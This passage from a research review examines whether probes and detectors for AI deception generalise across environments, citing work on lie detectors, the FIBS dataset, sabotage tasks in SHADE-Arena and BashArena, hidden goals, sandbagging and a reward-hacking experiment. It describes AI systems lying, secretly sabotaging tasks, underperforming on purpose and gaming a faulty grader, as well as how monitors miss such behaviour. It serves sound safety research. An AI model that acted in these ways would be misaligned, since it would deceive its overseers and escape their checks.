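A probe trained on several environments should rely less on shortcuts that differ between them, since a feature that helps in one may mislead in another. Adding environments raised held-out scores in some studies but did almost nothing in others.

### What the two-feature model predicts

In the earlier two-feature model, the behaviour signal has a separation of 1 everywhere, and the shortcut has a separation of 3 in training. Suppose instead that the shortcut's separation is drawn independently for each environment, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. It might be +3 in one environment and −2 in another.

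With one training environment, the shortcut typically gets three times the signal's weight, as before. With K environments of equal size, its weight falls for two reasons. The separations partly cancel, so their average is typically only 3/√K. The shortcut also varies more within each class of the pooled data, because its class averages differ between environments, and a linear classifier gives less weight to a feature with more spread. Relative to the signal,

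weight of the shortcut ≈ average separation / variance within a class

With nine environments, the average separation is typically 3/√9 = 1. The variance within a class is 3, with 1 from the responses themselves and (9 − 1)/4 = 2 from the differences between environments. The weight is therefore about 1/3.

| Training environments | Typical average separation | Variance within a class | Weight of the shortcut | AUROC where the shortcut is absent |
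|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.69 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 3.11 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

A probe that used only the signal would score 0.76, so most of the possible gain comes from the first few environments. Meanwhile, the in-distribution score falls from 0.987 with one environment to about 0.78 with nine, because the shortcut no longer points the same way in all of them.

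If every environment has the same shortcut with a separation of 3, the shortcut doesn't cancel out, so the weight stays at 3 and the AUROC at 0.59 however many environments the researcher adds. Partly shared shortcuts give results in between. With a mean separation of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, the weight levels off at 3/3.25, or 0.92, and the AUROC at about 0.70.

Unlike this model, a real probe has thousands of features and may be able to use a different shortcut for each dataset. Adding an environment can then weaken old shortcuts and introduce a new one. Fomin's prompt-attack probes had an in-distribution AUROC of at least 0.996 with 17 training datasets, so variety did not lower that score.

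More environments can also help simply because one of them may resemble the test environment. If one environment in ten is similar enough to help, a single training environment has a 10% chance of helping, and a set of nine has a 61% chance of including at least one that helps.

### Lie detectors trained on half the lie types

In August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported that variety in the training settings did not help their lie detectors. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, they got open models to lie in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. They then trained Gemma-3 models to answer whether a response was a lie, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full network. Their detectors are therefore fine-tuned language models, not probes.

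Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Longer training did not close the gap.

One study used two designs with Gemma-3-27B. In the one-to-all design, it trained a detector on a single type of lie and tested it on the rest. In the half-to-half design, it trained on half the types and tested on the other half. Detectors trained on a single type did not generalise, and combining datasets did not help. Most of the improvement from training came in the first 50 steps, or 400 examples, and did not carry over to new types of lie.

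Comparing a half split with leave-one-environment-out evaluation gives only a rough test of how the number of training environments affects results, because the test sets also differ. The half split is harder because it trains on fewer environments. With 12 environments, it would train on six, while leave-one-environment-out evaluation would train on 11.

How well a detector transferred depended mainly on how similar the training and test settings were. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. A detector trained on a setting where the model denies an ability involving ASCII text also worked well on a chess setting where the model plays badly after being warned that it will be shut down if its rating rises too high. In both settings, the model pretends to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost completely failed to detect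 this kind of deliberate underperformance.

This pattern could arise because a larger collection helps when it happens to include an environment similar to the test environment, or because the training environments share shortcuts. Hopkins and colleagues favour a related explanation, that each detector learned the surface form of its training environments. They also doubt some of the labels, and errors in them could independently limit transfer.

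### Adding models or adding benchmarks

Variety in training environments can help along one dimension and not another. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task would succeed. The network's inputs are text embeddings of the agent's actions and the environment's outputs, so it is not an activation probe. It also needs a few labelled attempts at each new task, usually four successes and four failures, to compare the other attempts with.

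One study used attempts by three agent models on three benchmarks, covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. To measure the effect of adding a second model to the training data, the researchers trained the network on attempts by one or two models and tested it on an unseen model's attempts at new tasks.

| Unseen model | AUROC after training on one other model | AUROC after training on both others |
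|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.768 and 0.776 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.814 and 0.820 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.763 and 0.826 | 0.837 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.835 |

Training on both of the other models worked better than training on either one alone in every case. Gill and colleagues attribute the gain to model diversity, because the second model attempted the same tasks as the first, but the second model also added more attempts to the training data. When the tested model was already in the training data, adding a second model raised the average AUROC only from 0.858 to 0.867, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain of 0.040 on unseen models. Keeping the training set the same size would show whether diversity caused the gain.

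Adding a second training benchmark did not improve the network's performance on an unseen benchmark, where it did no better than a network with random, untrained weights, whatever the size of the training set. There were only three benchmarks, however, so this test could only compare training on one with training on two. A network trained on all three performed as well as networks trained for each benchmark separately.

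Agents attempting the same tasks may differ mostly in style, while a new benchmark changes what counts as success. This suggests that adding agents to a reward-hacking dataset could help a safety probe generalize to new agents but not to new ways of cheating.

### Telling FIBS and its 28 families

A larger study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), separates the number of environments from the amount of data. It introduces FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a collection of 163,016 conversations in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. The label records whether the model's last response contains a statement the model should know is false, usually because the conversation contradicts it.

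| Group | Families | Share of examples | How the team made the examples | Sources or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 19 | 76% | Added a question about an earlier answer, with an honest or false reply | MASK, medical exams, common misconceptions |
| Models' own lies | 5 | 18% | Recorded models in games, under pressure or continuing a dishonest persona | Among Us, Werewolf, negotiation |
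| Special cases | 4 | 6% | Used a separate method for each family | False reports of tool results, questions about long book passages |

The team removed several obvious shortcuts. Every family contains equal numbers of honest and false responses, so knowing the family doesn't help predict the label. Within each family, honest and false examples also have similar lengths and message counts. More than 39,000 replies use fixed wording that appears under both labels. For example, "Yes, I was being straight with you" is honest after a true answer and false after a lie.

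For the main tests, the team trains the probe on all 28 families, rather than holding out one at a time, and evaluates it in settings outside the collection. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, an AI agent works on an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one assigned in its system prompt. After each step, the team adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compares the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes".

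The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions. On Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 73% of the SHADE-Arena steps after the sabotage began, at a 1% false positive rate. These results are somewhat optimistic because the team set the thresholds on the test data. The team also used a more specific question on BashArena, where its general questions gave more false alarms.

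Unlike the deception studies described earlier, three other tests use falsehoods that a reader can't identify from the transcript alone. In one, eight models had learned to hide a goal and deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the model didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. So probes can transfer to hidden falsehoods. But asking the models whether they had been truthful worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probes.

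### More examples helped, more families mostly did not

To test whether the 28 families mattered, Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the number of families the training examples came from while keeping the total number of examples fixed. They put the families in ten random orders. For each order, they trained probes on the first 1, 3, 7, 14 or all 28 families, as far as each family had enough examples. This produced 640 probes of four designs on Qwen3.5-397B, all tested on the same 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios.

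| Total training examples | Effect of using more families |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | Unclear, because results varied too much between orders |
| 6,000 | 15 clear gains, nine of them over a single family |
| 15,000 | The mean AUROC changed by at most 0.015 |
| 39,000 | The mean AUROC changed by at most 0.005 |

Of 108 comparisons between different numbers of training families, 16 showed a gain with a 95% interval above zero and one showed a loss. If there were no effect, chance would produce two or three such gains, so more families probably help a little. At 6,000 examples, the gains over a single family were 0.016 to 0.049 for the linear probe and a small neural network, and 0.038 for a small transformer.

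Adding examples helped more consistently. Increasing the training set from 39,000 examples to the full 152,980, while keeping all 28 families, raised the average AUROC for all four probe designs on each of the three largest models. The intervals for these gains excluded zero in nine of the 12 cases. Most gains were 0.01 or less.

Under the two-feature model, the small effect of variety has two possible explanations. The team's balancing may have left few shortcuts for additional families to cancel, or the families may share shortcuts that more variety within the collection can't remove. Nineteen of the families use the same follow-up method, and two versions of one model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote 47% of the final responses. By the definition of an environment used here, FIBS may contain far fewer than 28 independent environments.

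The high scores on SHADE-Arena make harmful shared shortcuts less likely, at least for that test. But SHADE-Arena also uses a follow-up question much like those in the training data, so a probe may learn most of what it needs from even one family. Variety may still matter for tests with a different format. MASK and Liars' Bench can't serve as fully new tests for these probes, because FIBS includes examples from both.

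### Changing the probe instead of the data

For some changes in format, a different probe design can substitute for more training environments. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, including harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks. They used long prompts, existing jailbreaks and automated attacks only for testing.

Including long prompts would have raised training costs more than tenfold for similar results, so the team instead changed how the probe combines its token scores. If an attack contains 20 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores 0, the average score is 0.5 in a 200-token prompt but 0.005 in a 20,000-token prompt. The team's MultiMax design uses the highest token score, which is 5 in both cases.

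The new design improved accuracy on long prompts, but broad generalisation also required varied training data. The two changes together did not fully solve the problems with jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, or make adaptive attacks much less successful. The training data included multi-turn conversations, so training on an environment does not guarantee good results on new examples from it.

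A more flexible probe can also improve the in-distribution score more than the held-out score. On FIBS validation data, the small transformer had an AUROC of 0.998, while linear probes averaged 0.925 across layers. On SHADE-Arena, the AUROCs of the four probe designs were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. Kimi K3 was an exception, with AUROCs of 0.98 for the transformer and 0.89 for the linear probe.

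Fomin's results were less encouraging. Of the seven fixes he tried for his prompt-attack probes, including the deletions described earlier, the best raised held-out accuracy by only 0.7 points and the worst lowered it by 1.75 points.

The direction between the class averages is a simpler probe than a fitted boundary and may perform almost as well in new environments. In *Geometry-Lite*, fitted boundaries did no better than this direction on the held-out benchmark. The two-feature model, however, predicts that with nine environments a fitted boundary would score 0.75 where the shortcut is absent, compared with 0.69 for the class-average direction, which doesn't account for how much the shortcut varies. Overfitting may have cancelled that advantage in the real data.

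### One general probe or several targeted ones

If types of deception differ enough, a developer could train a separate probe for each instead of one for all of them. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They trained every probe on true statements paired with an honest or a dishonest instruction, but varied the behaviour the instructions described, such as evasion, concealment or lying under pressure.

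| Probe | Mean AUROC on ten deception datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit, because the team used each dataset's labels to pick its probe. Some of the advantage is real, though. When the team picked a probe using one half of a dataset, that probe ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice among the 16 probes.

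The team also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception, so it knew in advance which probe should match each dataset. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 datasets and was among the three best probes on eight. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps in choosing a probe, but doesn't reliably identify the best one. Many of the probes also gave similar scores to the same responses, so the 16 instructions produced fewer than 16 independent detectors.

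Targeted probes helped most where the standard probe did worst. On MASK's questions about well-known facts, a probe trained on lying under pressure raised the AUROC from the standard probe's 0.374 to 0.697. On a game where the model is explicitly told to lie, the best targeted probe raised the AUROC only from 0.984 to 0.985.

Across the team's 2,000 training setups, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Changing the topic of the statements was therefore much less useful than changing the kind of dishonesty. Datasets on a dozen different subjects would provide little useful variety if they all used the same instruction.

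Running several probes at once can raise more false alarms. Five probes that each flag 1% of harmless responses could together flag up to 5%. To keep the total at 1%, the developer might have to limit each probe to about 0.2%, which would lower its detection rate. A fair comparison would give the general probe and the set of targeted probes the same total false positive rate.

The FIBS results show that one general probe can work across many settings, but they don't contradict the case for targeted probes. The FIBS probes were trained on far more data, often read larger models and were evaluated on different tests. No study has compared a general FIBS probe with targeted probes trained on the same data.

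### Dropping environments that transfer poorly

An environment's leave-one-environment-out score measures how well a probe trained on the other environments works on that one. A low score doesn't show that training on the environment makes the probe worse elsewhere, so it isn't by itself a reason to remove the environment from the training set.

This can go wrong in the two-feature model, for example if the shortcut has separations of +3, +3 and −3 in environments A, B and C.

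| Design | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | AUROC on C | AUROC where the shortcut is absent, training on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Drop C | 0.987 | 0.987 | – | 0.59 |

The score for each environment (A, B and C) comes from the fold that holds it out. C is the only environment that stops the probe from relying on the shortcut. Dropping C because it looks like a bad environment makes the scores for A and B nearly perfect, but the final probe then does much worse where the shortcut is absent.

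Removing a difficult environment also raises the average. After fine-tuning, the average AUROC in *RH-Detect* was 0.895 over six sources. Leaving out School of Reward Hacks would raise it to 0.929 without changing any detector.

Adding a training environment sometimes lowers a probe's score on a held-out one, as the other datasets of hidden instructions did when Fomin held out LLMail. To check for this, a researcher can train with and without the suspect environment and compare the scores on several environments that are in neither training set. The final test must use environments that played no part in deciding whether to keep the suspect one. The report should still include results for the suspect environment even if the researcher removes it from training.

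Unreliable labels are a better reason to remove an environment than a low score, and so are examples that show a different behaviour from the one the probe should detect. A researcher can check for both problems by reading examples before training any probes.

### An experiment that isolates the number of environments

Adding a training environment usually also adds examples, and it may introduce a new format or make the training data more similar to the test data. To isolate the effect of the number of environments, a researcher has to control for these other changes.

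Suppose a researcher has 20 environments and reserves six for testing, leaving 14 for training. Each of the 14 has at least 2,800 examples, half positive and half negative. Every probe trains on 2,800 examples in total.

| Training environments | Examples from each | Subsets to draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | All 14 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 20 |
| 4 | 700 | 20 |
| 7 | 400 | 20 |
| 14 | 200 | 1, with 20 different samples of examples |

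Drawing many subsets prevents one unusually good or bad environment from determining the result. With all 14 environments, the 20 repeats differ only in which examples they use, so they measure the variation from sampling examples. The design needs 94 probes, which is practical for logistic regression. The researcher should fix the layer and other settings in advance, since a probe trained on one environment has no second training environment to use for choosing them.

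The researcher tests all the probes on the same six environments. For each environment, they average the AUROC over the subsets of each size and subtract one average from another. This gives six paired differences for each comparison, however many subsets they draw.

The same collection can answer related questions if the researcher changes one thing at a time.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it measures |
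|---|---|---|
| One environment against seven | Total examples and test environments | Number of environments |
| Four similar environments against four varied ones | Number and total examples | Variety |
| 700 examples against 2,800 from each of the same four | The environments | Amount of data |
| Four that include one with the test's format against four that do not | Number and total examples | Resemblance to the test |

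The researcher should define similarity between environments before looking at any probe scores, using facts such as the format, the model that wrote the text and the method of eliciting the behaviour. Grouping environments by how well probes transfer between them would be circular, because the experiment measures transfer.

Random subsets of seven environments tend to be more varied than random subsets of two, so comparing subsets by size still partly measures the effect of variety. To separate the two effects, the researcher can draw small and large subsets from a single group of similar environments, then repeat this with subsets spread evenly over several groups. If the score rises with the number of environments only in the second case, the gain comes from variety.

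If adding environments has no effect, it helps to train a separate probe on part of each test environment and score it on the rest. If the leave-one-environment-out probes score about as well as these, there is little left to gain. If they score much worse, the training environments may share a shortcut, or the behaviour may look different in the activations of the test environments. More environments made the same way would then be unlikely to help, so it makes sense to vary the format, the author model or the method of eliciting the behaviour.

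## What a held-out score does and does not show

A developer usually wants to know how well a probe will work on data that nobody has collected yet. The average score from a leave-one-environment-out evaluation estimates this if the new environment resembles a fresh draw from the process that produced the old ones. Safety datasets rarely meet this condition exactly, so the average can be too high or too low.

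### When the average predicts the next environment

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state the assumption formally for image classifiers. The training and test environments are all random draws from a "meta-distribution", a probability distribution over environments, and the examples are random draws from each environment. The average held-out score estimates the expected score over such draws.

A single new environment can still be far from the average. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) derives forecast intervals for a model's error in one new domain. These intervals have guaranteed coverage when the domains are independent draws from one distribution. A rougher forecast uses only the ranks of the scores. If K old environments and one new one are independent draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new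 one scores below all the others with probability 1/(K + 1). It scores above them all with the same probability.

On Fomin's six attack-only datasets, the held-out detection rate on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%. The rate on a seventh dataset from the same process would have about a 71% chance (5/7) of falling inside this range and about a 14% chance of falling below it. The average of 73.2% is a poor guide to the rate on any one new source of attacks, even one from the same process.

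However, public datasets are not random draws. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) argues that without information about the test domains, a practical number of training domains is too small to give a useful estimate of the expected error. It adds that no method can generalise to every possible domain, so a developer has to make some assumption about the new one.

### When the score is too high

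Held-out scores are too high when the environments share a shortcut that the deployment lacks. Fomin lists shared methodology as a reason his evaluation could understate the gap in deployment.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides a direct comparison. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, which pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. Its 450 prompts form eight groups, including questions with double meanings and questions about historical events, and each fold held out one group. Tsatsos then trained on all eight groups and tested on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors with 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

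| Model | AUROC on held-out XSTest groups | AUROC on OR-Bench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 0.091 |

Every fold tested a new type of prompt, but the same team had written all the types to the same plan. The held-out average was therefore a reasonable estimate of the score on another XSTest group, but much too high for OR-Bench. Some of the difference may come from the labels, because OR-Bench's moderation process may define harm differently. A developer can check for this problem by reserving one dataset that different people made with a different method, and testing on it once after finishing the folds.

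Leave-one-environment-out evaluation also does not measure resistance to an adversary who changes an attack in order to evade the probe.

### When the score is too low

The final probe trains on every environment, while each fold's probe trains on all but one. This makes little difference when there are many environments, but with three, each fold's probe trains on only two, so the held-out scores may noticeably underestimate how well the final probe does. This matches the two-feature model, where most of the gain came from the first few environments.

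A larger error arises when much of the deployment traffic resembles the training data. Suppose 80% of attacks come from familiar sources, where the probe catches 99%, and 20% come from new sources, where it catches 73%. The overall detection rate is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 73% = 93.8%

The 99% comes from the in-distribution score and the 73% from the held-out score, so the developer needs both. They also need the 80%, which they can estimate by reading a sample of real traffic. This calculation works for detection rates and false positive rates at a fixed threshold, but not for AUROC, which also depends on comparisons between examples from different sources.

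### The case for in-distribution validation

If a developer trains a probe on a random, labelled sample of deployment traffic, in-distribution validation measures how well the probe will work in deployment, because new traffic comes from the same process. A shortcut that works throughout that traffic will keep working as long as the process stays the same. Leaving out a source removes data that the final probe will be trained on, and averaging over sources with equal weights gives a rare source as much influence as a common one. The developer could reasonably say that the transfer gap measures a problem the probe will not face.

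The traffic a probe monitors can change after training. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated February to December 2023, in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The detector uses the text of prompts rather than activations, but a probe trained once would face the same new attacks.

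The same study shows how a developer can keep in-distribution validation useful. When the team retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels, the miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues say retraining this way fails on completely new attacks, and a separate monitoring method found some that the retrained detector had missed. Their timeline is partly simulated, since they sampled many of the jailbreaks by their popularity on a website.

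For a probe trained on real traffic, holding out the most recent weeks instead of a random sample is a good compromise. This treats each period as an environment and tests the probe on data newer than its training data, as in actual use. The score is a fair estimate of performance in the near future, while leaving out whole sources shows how the probe might perform on an unfamiliar kind of traffic.

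A developer can also watch for changes in the distribution of a classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor that compares recent scores with earlier ones. It detected 86.8% of the changes the researchers introduced. But on mixed production traffic, its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless they recalibrated it on representative traffic. Most of the changes were made by adding harmful prompts to harmless traffic, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a drop in the classifier's accuracy.

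The monitored language model can change too, and folds that all use one model can't measure the effect. The effect was small in Tsatsos's experiments, which trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions with further training. The probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

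### Missing information or the wrong direction

When a held-out score is low, the activations may lack the necessary information, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. A second probe, trained on part of the held-out environment and tested on the rest, gives an approximate ceiling for probes trained on that environment. If the second probe's score is also low, a linear probe at that layer cannot recover the information, the labels are unreliable, or there are too few examples. If its score is high, the information is present but the original probe did not detect it.

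Yoo and Skapars made this comparison for their role-play probe, which transferred much better when restricted to a few directions chosen with target labels. The candidates were 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations vary most. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target environment, and stopped when the gain was 0.001 or less. The probe's weights always came from the role-plays, and they tested it on target examples not used in the search.

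Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without any target data. A language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely that contrast was to apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating twice.

| Probe | AUROC on trading reports | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-plays, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
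| Trained on role-plays, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-plays, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target environment | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The role-play probe's AUROC on sandbagging was 0.394 below a perfect score. Training on the target environment closed about two thirds of that gap (0.263), so missing information can explain at most the remaining third.

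The ceiling set by a second probe trained on the target environment can be too high, because that probe can learn shortcuts there. In the sandbagging data, a question's topic nearly determines the label, so a score of 0.869 may partly reflect topic. Choosing components with target labels has the same weakness. The components chosen by the language model don't have this weakness, and they improved the score far more on trading reports than on sandbagging, so the evidence that role-plays contain a transferable deception signal is stronger for trading reports.

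### Wrong or inconsistent labels

A probe can also get a low score because the test labels are wrong. Suppose a share a of the examples labelled positive are really negative, a share b of those labelled negative are really positive, and the errors are random. A perfect detector ranks a pair correctly when both labels are right and incorrectly when both are wrong. When only one is wrong, the two examples belong to the same class, so the ranking is a coin flip. Its measured AUROC is therefore

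(1 − a)(1 − b) + ½[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] = 1 − (a + b)/2

If a quarter of the labels in each class are wrong, even a perfect detector scores only 0.75.

Lie data can have high error rates before review. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled a response a lie if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. When GPT-5 reviewed these labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. In the self-sycophancy setting, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message itself, 46% were unstable. Some errors in the sycophancy data arose because answers sometimes change at random, and the original rule counted every change towards the user's view as sycophancy.

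Random errors probably don't explain why these lie detectors transferred poorly. The main experiments used the revised labels, and the detectors had an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on. By the formula, a + b could then be at most 0.10, which is too little to lower a perfect detector's AUROC to the 0.70–0.75 that these detectors reached on other types.

Systematic label errors are a more plausible cause because a detector can learn them. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in character. If its statements in that role are labelled as lies, a detector can score well by recognising the change of role, then fail in settings where the role doesn't change. A high in-distribution score is therefore only weak evidence that the labels are free of systematic errors.

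Evaluators can check the labels by having a second judge relabel a random sample from every environment, without seeing the probe's scores, and reporting how many labels change in each class. Cooney and colleagues similarly audited one setting in Liars' Bench, where a model supposedly lies by giving wrong answers to questions about hazardous science. Their automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If all the disputed labels are wrong, a perfect detector would score about 0.77 against the original labels. The answer key was part of the problem, and the team estimates that roughly a third of the underlying question set may be mislabelled.

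A false statement is also not a lie if the model believes it. Cooney and colleagues tested an older model that its developers had trained to treat the user as female and deny knowing the user's gender. On new prompts where gender mattered only indirectly, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Some of its denials may therefore have been accurate. If so, the evaluation would penalize a detector for correctly scoring them as honest.

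### Different behaviours with the same name

Even an accurate label such as "deception" can cover several behaviours, including inventing a fact, hiding a goal and agreeing with a user's mistake, and a model may represent these differently. Ying and colleagues found evidence for both a general truth direction and directions specific to particular domains. The similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicted almost exactly how well one would work on the other's data (R² of at least 0.95). Further training of the language model had made sycophantic lies more distinct from other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a detector trained on many kinds.

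To check whether the environments represent different behaviours, a researcher can train a probe on each environment and test it on all the others. Suppose the labels are accurate and probes score well on the environments they were trained on. If probes then transfer well within groups of environments but poorly between groups, the groups may represent different behaviours. The groups could also have different shortcuts, so the comparison should include environments that show the same behaviour in different formats.

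Another approach is to keep the behaviour fixed and change how it arises. Cooney and colleagues did this by making a model conceal its knowledge of the user's gender with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning. Their probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, compared with a median of 0.65 on the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning probably caused much of the drop. A probe that followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design was close to chance even on the prompted model, which suggests that the behaviour itself caused its poor performance.

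If the behaviours differ, targeted probes may help. On sandbagging, Natarajan and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657 by training on instructions about concealment. Training one general probe on more varied instructions may not help. When Cooney and colleagues tried this with Natarajan and colleagues' training data on 31 language models, median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original instructions.

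### Text-only baselines for high scores

A high held-out score shows that a probe works in new environments, but a classifier that reads only the text might work just as well. The comparison is fair only if both are evaluated on the same folds. Classifiers based on word counts did well on the random splits of Wang and colleagues, but they could still fail on a new source where a probe succeeds.

Comparing a probe with an existing text classifier helps in choosing between them, but it doesn't show what the activations contributed if the two were trained on different data. In Fomin's tests, where the training data differed, a probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 3.7%, while Llama Guard caught 28.9% at a rate of 3.0%. On directly harmful requests, Llama Guard caught 97.4% and the probe 64.7%.

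Tsatsos trained text-only classifiers on the same eight XSTest folds as the probes. The best one, which counts short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728. The probes beat it in every fold on all four models, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. On OR-Bench the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes beat it by 0.11, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20 on the four models. The activations helped on both datasets, but XSTest alone would have exaggerated how much, because its two classes share alarming words, which handicaps a text classifier.

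Deleting a suspicious part of the text is a useful additional test. In one experiment, a probe for whether a model believed it was being monitored had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting the one tag in the prompt that stated whether the user was on the free tier lowered it to 0.50. Deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88, so the probe had mostly detected the tag.

For some behaviours, the right baseline is even simpler than a trained classifier. In a 2026 experiment on reward hacking, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, to solve arithmetic problems using a faulty automatic grader that also accepted a particular wrong answer, which the prompt gave as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998 on new prompts, but checking whether the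 answer matched the hint was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. On the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe scored only 0.565, so it gave almost no early warning.

The researcher then changed the grader to require several lines of working, hoping to produce a hack that was harder to see in the output. The model solved the problems instead of hacking the grader, so the experiment could not test whether a probe would catch a hack that a text check misses.
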